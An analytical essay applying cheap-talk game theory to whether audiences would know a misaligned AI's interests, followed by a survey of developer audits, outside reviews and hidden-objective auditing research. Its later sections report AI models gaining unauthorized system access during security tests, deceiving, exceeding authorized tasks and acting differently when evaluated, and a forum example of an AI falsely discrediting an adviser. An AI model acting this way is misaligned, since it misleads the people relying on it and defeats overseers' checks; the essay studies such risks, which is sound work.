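# Whether a misaligned AI's divergent interests would be common knowledge to its audience

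## Cheap talk and the assumption that listeners know the speaker's interests

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked by the listener at the time. A dealer's praise for a used car is cheap talk, but a three-year warranty isn't, because the dealer has to pay if the car turns out to be bad. Game theorists have shown that when the speaker stands to gain from the listener's decision, how much a rational listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far apart their interests are. If the gap is wide enough, and both of them know it, the listener learns nothing.

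A misaligned AI is one that pursues ends its users or makers would not endorse, and some people who study such systems expect them to be very good at persuading humans. Much of what a chatbot tells its users is cheap talk in the technical sense, since the text costs almost nothing to produce and users often cannot check it on the spot. The theory seems to imply that people would stop listening to a misaligned AI, but only if they knew that its aims differed from theirs.

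### Senders, listeners and babbling

The simplest formal setting has two parties. A sender who knows something sends a message to a listener (economists write "receiver"), who then takes an action that matters to both. In their survey of this literature, Blume, Lai and Lim treat such games as the archetype of situations where communication is essential, because the sender's information can reach the decision only through the message. The message affects payoffs only through the listener's action.

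An equilibrium in such a game is a pair of habits, one for speaking and one for responding, where neither party would gain by changing only its own habit. One equilibrium, which economists call babbling, always exists. If the listener ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make the messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the listener is right to ignore them.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of graduate lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes two extremes. When sender and listener want exactly the same thing, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, as when one of two friends who want to meet names a café. When their interests are directly opposed, so that one's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium leaves both just as well off as babbling would. This result requires exact opposition. It does not hold in general if the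 sender merely ranks the listener's options in reverse order and the two differ in how strongly they feel about them. Thomas Schelling had already noted the contrast between common and opposed interests in 1960. Most real speakers' interests fall between these extremes.

### A model with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the sender's and listener's interests are partly aligned. The sender's private information is a single number, the state t, which in the textbook version is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees t and sends a message, and the listener then picks an action a. The listener wants the action to match the state and has a loss of (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so the sender wants the action to be t + b. The number b is the sender's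 bias, the gap between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the listener.

Suppose an engineer knows how much a town ought to spend on flood defences, on a scale from nothing (0) to all the town can afford (1), but always wants it to spend 0.1 more. If the council took the engineer's figure at face value, the engineer would add 0.1. A council that expected this would subtract 0.1, the engineer would then add 0.2, and so on without end. So precise honesty cannot be an equilibrium, however small the engineer's bias is.

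Vagueness can be. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect cuts the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval the true state lies in. (Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) found a counterexample to these and supplied a correct proof; the theorem itself was right.)

The number of intervals follows from a short calculation. A listener who learns only that the state lies in a certain interval does best by choosing its midpoint. A sender whose state falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or else senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. The boundary sender's favourite action, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This works out to a simple rule: each interval is longer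 than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length x, then N intervals together have length Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total has to equal 1. Since x must be greater than zero, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With the engineer's bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages, which meets the condition, and 1.2 for three, which does not. So the engineer can say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3. The council spends 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". An engineer who knows that the right figure is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the boundary holds. "Low" covers three tenths of the range and "high" covers seven tenths, so a message that goes against the sender's known leaning narrows down the state more than one that goes along with it.

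A smaller bias allows more distinct messages. Three are possible at b = 0.05 and seven at b = 0.01. As b rises towards 1/4, the cut between "low" and "high" falls to zero, and at 1/4 or above no sender would say "low". Only babbling is left, so the council spends 0.5 whatever the engineer tells it.

Even with a bias of a quarter of the scale, the engineer and the council agree that greater need calls for greater spending, but their disagreement over the amount is enough to make talk useless. The result looks so relevant to AI partly because a system would not have to be hostile to anyone for its words to lose their value. The exact threshold should not be taken too seriously, because it depends on assuming a uniform distribution and squared losses.

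Both parties lose from this. With b = 0.1, the council's average loss is 0.083 under babbling and 0.031 with the two-word vocabulary, and the engineer's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. Sobel and Crawford proved, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. If they settle on that one, the listener does better as the two sets of preferences grow more similar. But they may not settle on it, because babbling remains an equilibrium even when their interests nearly coincide.

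### Where the listener's knowledge enters

Only t is private information in the model. The bias b is part of the rules of the game, which both players know before anyone speaks. With two messages, the cut falls at 0.5 − 2b and the council's two actions are 0.25 − b and 0.75 − b, so the council could not work out what "high" meant without knowing b. The engineer could not decide when to say "high" without knowing how the council would respond, which requires knowing what the council believes about b.

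Economists call a fact like this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement to a full room normally creates common knowledge among the people present. Sending each of them the same news in a private letter does not, because each reader is unsure what the others have read. The distinction matters in the model. If the council knew the engineer's bias but the engineer believed the council did not, the council could subtract 0.1 from most of the engineer's inflated figures and recover the truth. The 1982 results do not cover that case, or the case of a listener who is unsure whether the sender is honest.

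The assumption is reasonable for many of the speakers economists had in mind, because their jobs make their interests clear. A legislator who meets a lobbyist knows who is paying for the visit, and a customer knows that the salesman works on commission.

If the council wrongly believes that the engineer has no bias, it takes every figure at face value. An engineer who knows this reports t + b, or 1 if t + b would exceed 1, and the council acts on that figure. The table compares this outcome with the equilibrium that has the most messages when both sides know b.

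| Bias b | Most messages possible, b known | Average action, b known | Average action, listener believes b is 0 | Listener's average loss, b known | Listener's average loss, listener believes b is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

When both sides know the sender's bias, the average action stays at 0.50 however large the bias is, because the listener corrects for it. Messages may still help the listener fit the action to the state. When the listener is mistaken about the bias, the average action rises as the bias grows. An informed listener would ignore a sender with a bias of 0.5, but a mistaken listener takes that sender's favourite action in half of all cases and the nearest available action in the rest.

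The last two columns show that with a mild bias, the mistaken listener is better off than the informed one. Being misled by 0.1 harms the listener less than being limited to two words, and in this model the advantage lasts until the bias reaches roughly a third of the scale. Knowing the sender's interests protects the listener from manipulation but reduces the information they receive. The protection clearly outweighs that loss only when the bias is large, which is the case that people worried about misaligned AI have in mind.

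### The credibility argument

Applying this reasoning to AI gives what can be called the credibility argument. The version below is a reconstruction from the theory and does not quote any proponent.

1. A misaligned AI's interests diverge from those of its audience.
2. The audience knows that they diverge. **(This is the step under test.)**
3. A rational audience discounts what a speaker with known divergent interests tells it.
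4. So a misaligned AI could achieve little by words alone.

Given the first two steps, the theory supports the discounting well, and in some respects the AI case suits the argument even better than the engineer's. The engineer's wishes change with the facts, whereas a system that wanted to avoid being shut down would want the same decision whether or not it was safe. It would therefore always send whichever message made shutdown least likely. The operators, knowing this, would learn nothing from the message and would decide based on what they already believed.

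The divergence has to be large and concern the matter under discussion. A system whose interests diverge only slightly falls in the upper rows of the table, where talk remains informative. If its interests diverge only on some topics, users have good reason to listen to it on the others. "Rational" means that listeners draw the correct inference from a known bias and act on it, and whether real people do so is a question for experiments.

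"Words alone" excludes a mathematical proof that the listener can verify and software that the listener can run and test, since neither is cheap talk. In the model, the sender also speaks only once, to a listener it will never meet again, so the model leaves out any trust a speaker builds over months of useful work. An AI system that mixed a few uncheckable claims in with many checkable results would be using more than words, even if each of those claims was cheap talk on its own.

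Even granting all of this, the argument has some force as long as the audience knows that the sender's interests differ from its own. If the audience doesn't know, the columns for the mistaken listener apply. Divergent interests then do not limit the sender's influence, and a larger bias moves the listener further.

### The comparison with human advisers

A similar but weaker argument appears in an exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. In a 2026 post, Cody Rushing argued that powerful misaligned AIs would by default be extremely persuasive. In the post's main example, a politician's AI system falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The AI has been right about many surprising things before, and the staff reports and constituents' letters that seem to confirm its claim have also passed through AI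 systems.

A commenter doubted, with low stated confidence, that AI persuasion would be a big deal unless the AIs were superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. The commenter wrote that human technical advisers are often quite misaligned already: they overstate the threats their own field deals with, and some have political biases. They have a fair amount of influence on politicians without being "extremely persuasive", and democracies have survived politicians sometimes trusting them too much and sometimes too little. The commenter expected AI persuasion to go much the same way, unless decision-makers came to depend on their advisers so heavily that they could no longer understand the issues even with help from advisers who disagreed. The commenter also suspected that developers would not let AIs say whatever they wanted on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

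This corresponds to the b = 0.1 row of the table, where the listener knows the bias and the sender can still convey some information, so it does not predict babbling. The commenter did not appeal to cheap talk theory, but much of the comparison's force also depends on the listener knowing the speaker's interests. A minister generally knows that the adviser from the defence staff will dwell on military threats, and can allow for that.

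Rushing replied that the post was about much stronger systems than the comparison suggested, ones that outperform humans at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. Such an AI might not need to be that persuasive, since most of its influence would come by other routes. It would earn trust by visibly succeeding across many areas. Decision-makers would get information through its summaries of the documents and conversations they relied on. It would also have more reach than human advisers, who have found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once. Rushing guessed that misaligned human advisers had done limited damage partly for that reason, and partly because politicians still did nearly all of the important thinking themselves, including about their advisers' incentives.

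Of these points, reach damages the credibility argument least, because a thousand listeners who know the bias can discount what they hear as well as one can. Trust earned through useful work bears directly on whether listeners know the speaker's interests, since people who have come to trust an adviser may stop asking what it is after. The AI's position between people and their information is the most difficult point for the theory. In the model, a listener who ignores the sender falls back on beliefs the sender did not influence, which is why babbling leaves the council at a harmless 0.5. A politician whose briefings all come through the AI has no such beliefs, so knowing the system's interests might not make the politician much safer.

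The post cited a meta-analysis which concluded that AIs can match humans at persuasion, with a caution about publication bias. That finding does not settle a dispute about much stronger systems. The commenter could point to a real historical record, but it covers human advisers, who compete with one another and whose employers and careers are visible. Rushing was forecasting systems that did not yet exist. When the commenter asked for a concrete belief that an AI could instil with catastrophic results, Rushing had no particular one to give, but suggested that many decisions, none of them catastrophic alone, could add up to a catastrophe. Rushing gave the example of a politician who comes to distrust or dismiss particular human advisers. The commenter then conceded part of the point, agreeing that the temptation to defer to AIs that strong on every question of strategy would probably be big,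 but preferred to attribute this to the systems' competence rather than to persuasion.

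## What a listener should believe when the speaker's interests are uncertain

The flood engineer's council either knew the engineer's bias exactly or wrongly believed there was none. Someone consulting an AI system is usually less sure, and thinks the system probably shares their interests but might not. Their trust in what it tells them should depend mostly on how likely misalignment seemed before it answered.

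### A worked example of pooling

Suppose a manager asks an AI system whether a plan is good or bad. Before hearing the answer, the manager thinks the two are equally likely. The system is either honest or misaligned, and the manager cannot tell which. An honest system knows the answer and gives it. A misaligned system wants the plan to go ahead regardless of its merits, so it always answers "good". The manager assigns probability h to the system being honest.

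Economists call the misaligned type's behaviour pooling, because it gives the same answer that an honest sender with a good plan would give. The manager can still work out what the answer is worth. With probability 1/2 the plan is good, and both types say so. With probability 1/2 it is bad, and then the manager hears "good" only if the system is misaligned, which has probability 1 − h. So the manager hears "good" with probability 1/2 + (1 − h)/2, and the share of those cases in which the plan really is good is

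(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − h)/2) = 1/(2 − h).

The answer "bad" is easier to interpret. Only the honest type ever gives it, so the plan is certainly bad.

Suppose the company gains 1 from carrying out a good plan and loses 4 from carrying out a bad one. The manager should then carry out the plan only if at least 80% sure that it is good.

| Trust beforehand, h | Belief that the plan is good, after "good" | Belief that the sender is honest, after "good" | Does the manager go ahead? |
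|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Only just |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | No |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

In the bottom row, the listener knows that the sender is misaligned and learns nothing, which is the case the credibility argument describes. The manager goes ahead when h is at least 0.75. Below that, the manager turns down every plan, including the good ones an honest system recommends.

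A listener who needs confidence τ acts only if h, the probability that the system is honest, is at least 2 − 1/τ. This helps the credibility argument in one respect, because listeners can disregard a system without knowing that it is misaligned. If a decision requires 95% confidence, a 6% chance of misalignment is enough to stop the listener from acting on the message "good". But if 60% confidence is enough, the listener can still act on that message from a system that is twice as likely to be misaligned as honest.

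Common knowledge is not needed here, though it was in Crawford and Sobel's model. The misaligned type says "good" and the honest type tells the truth, whatever either thinks the manager suspects. So the manager needs only a personal estimate of h and a correct idea of how each type behaves.

The size of the bias does not appear in the formula, so a system that wants the plan adopted just enough to lie about it has the same effect on the manager as one that wants nothing else. Prior trust limits the effect of both. Hearing "good" multiplies the manager's prior odds that the plan is good by 1/(1 − h). At h = 0.9, the odds rise tenfold, which lifts a plan with a 10% chance of being good to 53%. Lifting it to 80% would take an h of about 0.97. So when the bias is only a possibility, unlike in the flood example, an extreme sender can be as influential as a mild one.

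### Right on average, wrong together

If 1,000 managers were in this position with h = 0.9, each with a different plan and a different system, 900 systems would be honest and 100 misaligned. The honest systems would say "good" 450 times and be right every time. The misaligned ones would say it 100 times and be right 50 times. Of these 550 answers, 500 would be true, or 91%, which is the confidence the formula gives.

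A rational listener's beliefs match the facts on average across all the situations the listener might have been in. A closely related property is that the average belief after the message equals the belief before it. Economists call a set of beliefs with this property "Bayes plausible" (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*). Here the manager's belief ends up at 0.91 with probability 0.55 and at 0 with probability 0.45, which averages out to the original 0.5. No sender can shift a rational listener's beliefs in one direction on average, if the average covers every type of sender the listener considered possible.

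The manager's belief of 0.91 after "good" is an average over honest and misaligned systems, but the manager faces only one system. If that system is honest, the belief is slightly too cautious. If it is misaligned, the belief is much too high, because only half the plans it calls good are good. The manager has still reasoned correctly, because the small errors in the 450 honest cases balance the large errors in the 100 misaligned ones.

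It is still rational for managers to trust the system when they cannot tell whether it is honest or misaligned. Over the 1,000 cases, managers who go ahead on "good" gain 500 from good plans and lose 200 on bad ones, for a net gain of 300. Managers who ignore the system gain nothing. If managers could tell the two types apart, they would gain 450, because they would avoid the total loss of 150 from following misaligned systems.

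The example so far gives every manager a different system, but a single AI model can advise millions of people, which changes the overall risk. Suppose a million managers with separate plans each consult their own adviser, and each adviser is independently misaligned with probability 0.1. The number of managers who go ahead with bad plans will almost always be within 1,000 of 50,000. Now suppose they all consult the same model, which is misaligned for all of them or for none. There is a 90% chance that it misleads nobody and a 10% chance that about 500,000 managers go ahead with bad plans. The expected number is still 50,000, and each manager has as much reason to trust the advice as before.

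Comparing the advice they received would not help the managers much, because a colleague who heard "good" about the same plan from the same model provides no additional evidence. Even a unanimous vote among people who all consulted it could be wrong. The more suspicious managers, those with an h below 0.75, would reject the advice, so differences in prior trust provide some protection that differences in reasoning do not.

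Sharing a sender also has an advantage. When one manager finds out that a plan the model called good was bad, everyone who hears of it learns that the model is misaligned, whereas exposing one of a million independent advisers reveals little about the rest. This helps only if people learn of it before most of them have acted on the advice. The example also leaves out repeated dealings, in which a misaligned sender may have reason to tell the truth for a while.

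### Why good news is harder to believe

The manager can take "bad" at face value but has to discount "good". A similar asymmetry appears in richer models. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied stock reports whose readers do not know whether the analyst's incentives agree with their own. They found that any such uncertainty prevents the analyst from revealing everything. An analyst with aligned incentives can credibly convey unfavourable information under certain conditions, but can never credibly convey favourable information. Rankings with a few broad categories instead of exact estimates, like those brokerages use, also arise in equilibrium.

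*Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) explains that an aligned adviser can convey information only through messages that a misaligned adviser would never choose. On the flood-defence scale, an engineer with a bias of 0.1 wants at least 0.1 spent even if the town needs nothing, and so would never argue for less. An unbiased engineer can therefore use low figures credibly, but only for needs of at most 0.1. If the biased type's bias were 0.3, that ceiling would rise to 0.3. A more extreme misaligned type may thus leave an honest type more that it can say credibly. In the manager's example, the misaligned type never says "bad", so the honest type can always say it and be believed.

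An AI system's advice deserves more trust when it goes against the system's suspected interests than when it reassures the listener. A power-seeking system would be less likely than an aligned one to recommend against giving itself more access. But to apply this, the listener has to know which outcomes a misaligned system would favor.

In Blanes i Vidal's model, an analyst is either honest and reports truthfully or biased and inflates forecasts. The investor's best response is a weighted average of the forecast taken literally and the forecast with the exaggeration removed. The weight on the literal reading is the forecast's credibility. Suppose, for illustration, that the underlying news follows a bell curve, that half of all analysts are biased, and that biased analysts add one standard deviation to whatever they know. A forecast's credibility is then 92% if it is two standard deviations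 below expectations, 62% if it matches them, and 18% if it is two standard deviations above them. Credibility falls as forecasts rise because very good news is rare, while inflated moderately good news is much more common.

In equilibrium the effect is stronger, because biased analysts exaggerate more as their news gets better, so investors are even warier of high forecasts. Beyond a certain point, a more optimistic forecast has no further effect on investors. In a related model where some listeners are naive, a sophisticated listener may even respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action (Chen, 2011, *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*).

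Blanes i Vidal tested the theory on a large database of earnings forecasts. When the average analyst forecast earnings 10 cents above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it. When the forecast was 10 cents below, actual earnings were 13 cents below. Share prices rose by 0.15% on the day of the good news and fell by 0.7% on the day of the bad news, so the market's response was roughly as lopsided as the forecasts' reliability. Investors also took analysts' past forecasts into account. A forecast 10 cents above the consensus did not move the price when it came from an analyst whose past forecasts had mostly been too high, but it raised the price by 0.27% when it came from other analysts.

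This is good evidence that a market can discount a speaker whose interests are in doubt. But large institutions did most of the trading, and Blanes i Vidal notes that they are widely thought to know about analysts' conflicts of interest. They could also check past forecasts against published earnings. When users ask an AI system a kind of question it has never faced before, they have no record of how accurately it answers such questions.

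Blanes i Vidal also mentions Henry Blodget, a star analyst who publicly rated shares favourably while deriding them in private emails. His public ratings looked just like those of an analyst who meant them. After the emails revealed the difference, he was fined $4 million and barred from the industry for life.

### Asking the sender what it wants

A listener in doubt could ask the sender about its interests, but the answer would also be cheap talk. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves, for a simple version of the problem, that if good and bad senders all prefer more cooperation from the listener, the listener cannot use costless messages to tell them apart, and the only equilibrium is babbling. An AI system's statement that it is aligned fits this description, since honest and misaligned types would both like to be trusted. Even a very small cost can restore some information if it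 differs between good and bad senders.

That proof leaves open whether a listener could reward a sender for admitting its bias. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) examines this for a sender whose bias is either high or low, but never above a quarter of the scale. The sender first declares its bias, then learns the state and gives advice. The listener could reward a sender who admits to a high bias with a richer set of messages for its advice, which both sides value. With a single sender, no such offer works, because any reward large enough to stop a high-bias sender from posing as low-bias would also tempt a low-bias sender to pose as high-bias. This result covers only senders who don't randomize, and it sets aside the case where the listener ignores the advice. With two senders competing for one job, both can reveal their biases truthfully in equilibrium, because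 each also has to consider how its declaration affects its chance of being hired.

A listener may find indirect signs of a sender's type. *Analyst Reputation, Communication and Information Acquisition* (Meng, 2012) finds an equilibrium in which only aligned analysts make the effort to acquire information. The misaligned system in the manager's example has no reason to study the plan either, since it will say "good" whatever it finds. But a detailed analysis is weak evidence of alignment when an AI system can produce one with little effort, whether or not it used the analysis to reach its answer.

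### When hiding the bias helps

Uncertainty about the speaker's interests does not always hurt the listener. An engineer with a known bias of 0.3 can tell the council nothing. If the council instead thinks the engineer is equally likely to have a bias of 0.3 or no bias, there is an equilibrium with two messages, in which the council spends about 0.16 after hearing "low" and 0.60 after hearing "high". The unbiased engineer says "low" when the right figure is below 0.38, and the biased one says it only when the figure is below 0.08, so the council still learns something about the figure from the message.

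When the engineer is biased, both sides do better if the council doesn't know it. The council's average loss is 0.069, compared with 0.083 if it had known about the bias and ignored the advice, and the engineer's average loss falls from 0.173 to 0.119. But the council does worse when the engineer is unbiased, because that engineer could have given it exact figures if the council had known whom it was talking to. Over both cases, the council's average loss is 0.049 with the bias hidden and 0.042 with it known, so disclosure is slightly better for the council in this example.

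Disclosing a bias can also leave both parties worse off. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared rules that force an expert to disclose a bias with letting the expert reveal it only through cheap talk. They found that hiding the bias lets the more biased type communicate more precisely, and that in many scenarios both parties are better off without disclosure. According to Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, one such scenario is when the bias is not too large and the listener doesn't know its direction. Li, in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, found that disclosure never benefits either side when the direction is unknown.

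Li and Liu's own model shows that the conclusion depends on what the expert can do. Their expert can withhold information but cannot lie, and sometimes has none to give. A solar-panel salesperson who keeps quiet about whether leasing or buying is better may be hiding something or may not know. A customer who doesn't know which option pays the higher commission won't take the silence as evidence for either one, while a customer who does know will take it as a bad sign for the higher-commission option, and will overreact if the salesperson was just ignorant. But disclosing the commissions also puts pressure on informed salespeople to speak up, which helps the customer. Li and Liu found that disclosure is harmful on balance when the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed, and helpful otherwise.

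The gains from secrecy in the flood example offer little comfort about a severely misaligned AI, because they depend on a biased engineer who still wants spending to rise with need and so has something useful to convey. The system that always says "good" conveys no information, whether or not the managers know its type. It only makes honest systems' reports less informative, which is why the managers gained 450 when they could tell the types apart and only 300 when they couldn't.

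### When doubt removes the speaker's influence

There is also a result that favours the credibility argument. It concerns senders who care only about what the listener does, not about the facts. Such a sender can sometimes influence the listener even when the listener knows this, as in an example that Steg and colleagues take from Lipnowski and Ravid.

To illustrate with their numbers, suppose a seller offers a basic and a premium model and earns a commission of 1 on the first and 2 on the second. The customer is equally likely to need either one and doesn't know which. The right model is worth 4 to the customer, the wrong one 0, and buying nothing is worth 3. Without advice the customer buys nothing, because either model is worth only 2 on average.

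In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, a customer who needs the premium model always hears "premium". A customer who needs the basic one hears "basic" two times out of three and "premium" otherwise. A customer who hears "basic" knows it is true and buys. A customer who hears "premium" is 75% sure it is true. Buying is then worth 3, the same as not buying, and the customer buys half the time. The seller therefore expects a commission of 1 from either message, and so is willing to let the message depend on what the customer needs. The customer does slightly better than with no advice.

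This arrangement breaks down if the customer knows only that the premium commission is close to 2, not its exact value. A seller who earns 2.01 on it strictly prefers to say "premium" to every customer, and one who earns 1.99 strictly prefers "basic". Only a seller who earns exactly 2 is indifferent, which has probability zero. The messages would then reveal something about the seller's commission but nothing about the customer's needs, so the customer would stop listening. Changing how often the customer buys only changes which commission makes the seller indifferent.

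Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in 2010 that influence is always possible in a class of models where states have several dimensions. Diehl and Kuzmics proved in 2021 that, in Steg and colleagues' summary, no nontrivial equilibrium in these models survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) extends the result to general settings with finitely many actions. Barton argues that, because nobody knows another party's preferences perfectly, these equilibria do not describe realistic communication by senders who are indifferent to the facts.

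Uncertainty about interests therefore gave the misaligned AI its influence in the manager's example but removes the seller's influence here. This is because the manager's AI may be honest, whereas every possible seller is indifferent to the customer's needs, whatever the exact commission. Hearing "good" influences the manager because an honest system would say it only of a good plan. This influence doesn't depend on a misaligned AI being indifferent between its messages. Such an AI strictly prefers to say "good", and would still prefer it if its goals were slightly different.

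The seller example works the same way once some sellers are honest. If a share h of them tell the truth and the rest say "premium" to everyone, then "premium" is true with probability 1/(2 − h). The customer buys if h is above two thirds, and small variations in commission no longer matter. Doubt about whether the speaker is honest is more relevant to AI, because users wonder whether a system is misaligned at all, and most would assign a substantial probability to it being honest. The fragility result would apply to an audience that was certain a system was indifferent to the truth and unsure only of its exact goals.

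Steg and colleagues study the same kind of equilibrium, but in their analysis the listener still knows the sender's preferences, which now depend slightly on the facts. Babbling always survives such a change. Some informative equilibria do not, but when there are only two possible states, the sender can always get its best equilibrium payoff in one that is robust in their sense. In the seller's example, this is the equilibrium described above. It survives if the seller's preference for selling the premium model is slightly stronger when the customer needs it, because the customer can adjust how often to buy until the seller is again indifferent about what to tell customers who need the basic one. The equilibria that disappear are those in which neither message makes the customer certain which model they need, since the seller would then have to be exactly indifferent in both cases. Steg and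 colleagues deliberately do not require an equilibrium to survive every small change in the sender's preferences, because under that requirement the sender could never gain more from talk than from babbling.

Barton combined the two changes, making the speaker's preferences both slightly private and slightly dependent on the facts. A little sympathy for the listener, or a slight aversion to lying, can then make communication possible again. But Barton also found that a sympathetic insurance broker's cheap talk may fail to persuade a customer to move up through policies that each offer more cover than the last.

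## Concealed misalignment and who could know of it

The manager who asked an AI system about a plan started from an estimate of how likely the system was to be honest. Misalignment is concealed when the system's behaviour does not reveal it to users or testers, so the manager would learn little about such a system's aims by using it. The manager would have to base the estimate on what the developer, outside evaluators or a government had found out and passed on.

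Their findings may support the claim that AI systems in general may be misaligned, that this particular model is misaligned, or that it is misleading the manager now. Evidence for one claim can leave the others open. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would mislead its users in one answer out of 50. The chance that the present answer is misleading is then 0.4%. Proof that the model was misaligned would raise that chance only to 2%, and the manager would still have to guess which answers to doubt. In the earlier example, a manager who knew the system was misaligned could ignore it completely because it said "good" every time, but a system that rarely lies is harder to discount.

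### What developers can find out

A developer has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data, and logs of what it did in tests and in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of using this access: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI says each method has shortcomings.

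OpenAI's July 2026 post on the safety of long-running models described a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long stretches. While some staff had limited, monitored access to it, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI's own test results had made it look safer than it was. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to its safety overview for a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

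Anthropic had trouble establishing what its models had already done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case of similar severity.

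The wider scan is fairly good evidence that no similar break-in remains undiscovered in those transcripts, although a review by Claude is weaker evidence against a fault that all Claude models share. Misleading statements would be harder to find this way because they have no searchable marker like the web addresses that an intrusion leaves in the log.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the company's fullest public argument about hidden misalignment. Anthropic separately considers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. It rates severe misalignment of the second kind as very unlikely on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment of them. Each ground alone supports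 only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely", provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

A model with evaluation awareness recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. If it did this well, it could make both the alignment assessment and the experience with its predecessors look better than they should. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also claims that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. That could be true even if such misalignment were fairly common, so the claim gives a user little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

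Developers sometimes find misalignment before release and act on it. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

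The announcement concerned one named model and went against OpenAI's commercial interest, so it is easier to believe than a reassurance would be. But the tests exposed the misalignment, so the case is weak evidence about misalignment that tests would miss. It shows users of OpenAI's other models that the company will hold back a model that fails, but also that its training methods can produce one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", in an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

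### What outside evaluators can find out

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested how well auditors could find a hidden objective that had been deliberately trained into a language model. The model was trained to pursue whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, including behaviour it had never been rewarded for. Four teams who did not know this searched the model for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

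The fourth team had roughly the access of an ordinary customer, though far more time and skill. So the experiment suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if all four had run the same audit, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%.

That range greatly affects how much a clean audit should lower the estimated chance of misalignment. For the manager who puts that chance at 20%, and assuming auditors never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 6% if auditors find three in four hidden objectives, but only to about 17% if they find one in five. The researchers planted the objective deliberately, and one that arose by accident might be easier or harder to find. Models and auditing tools have improved a great deal since then.

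METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how an outside evaluator judges a real model when nobody knows whether it is misaligned. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results.

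The same doubt applies to the later models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

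METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of harm was low, but that does not mean they agreed that the models were aligned, and METR did not conclude that the models were honest. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to mislead a manager about a plan. A reassurance based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They said so in their review, so the public knew to trust the monitoring less, though not how much less. Without the review, even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to tell.

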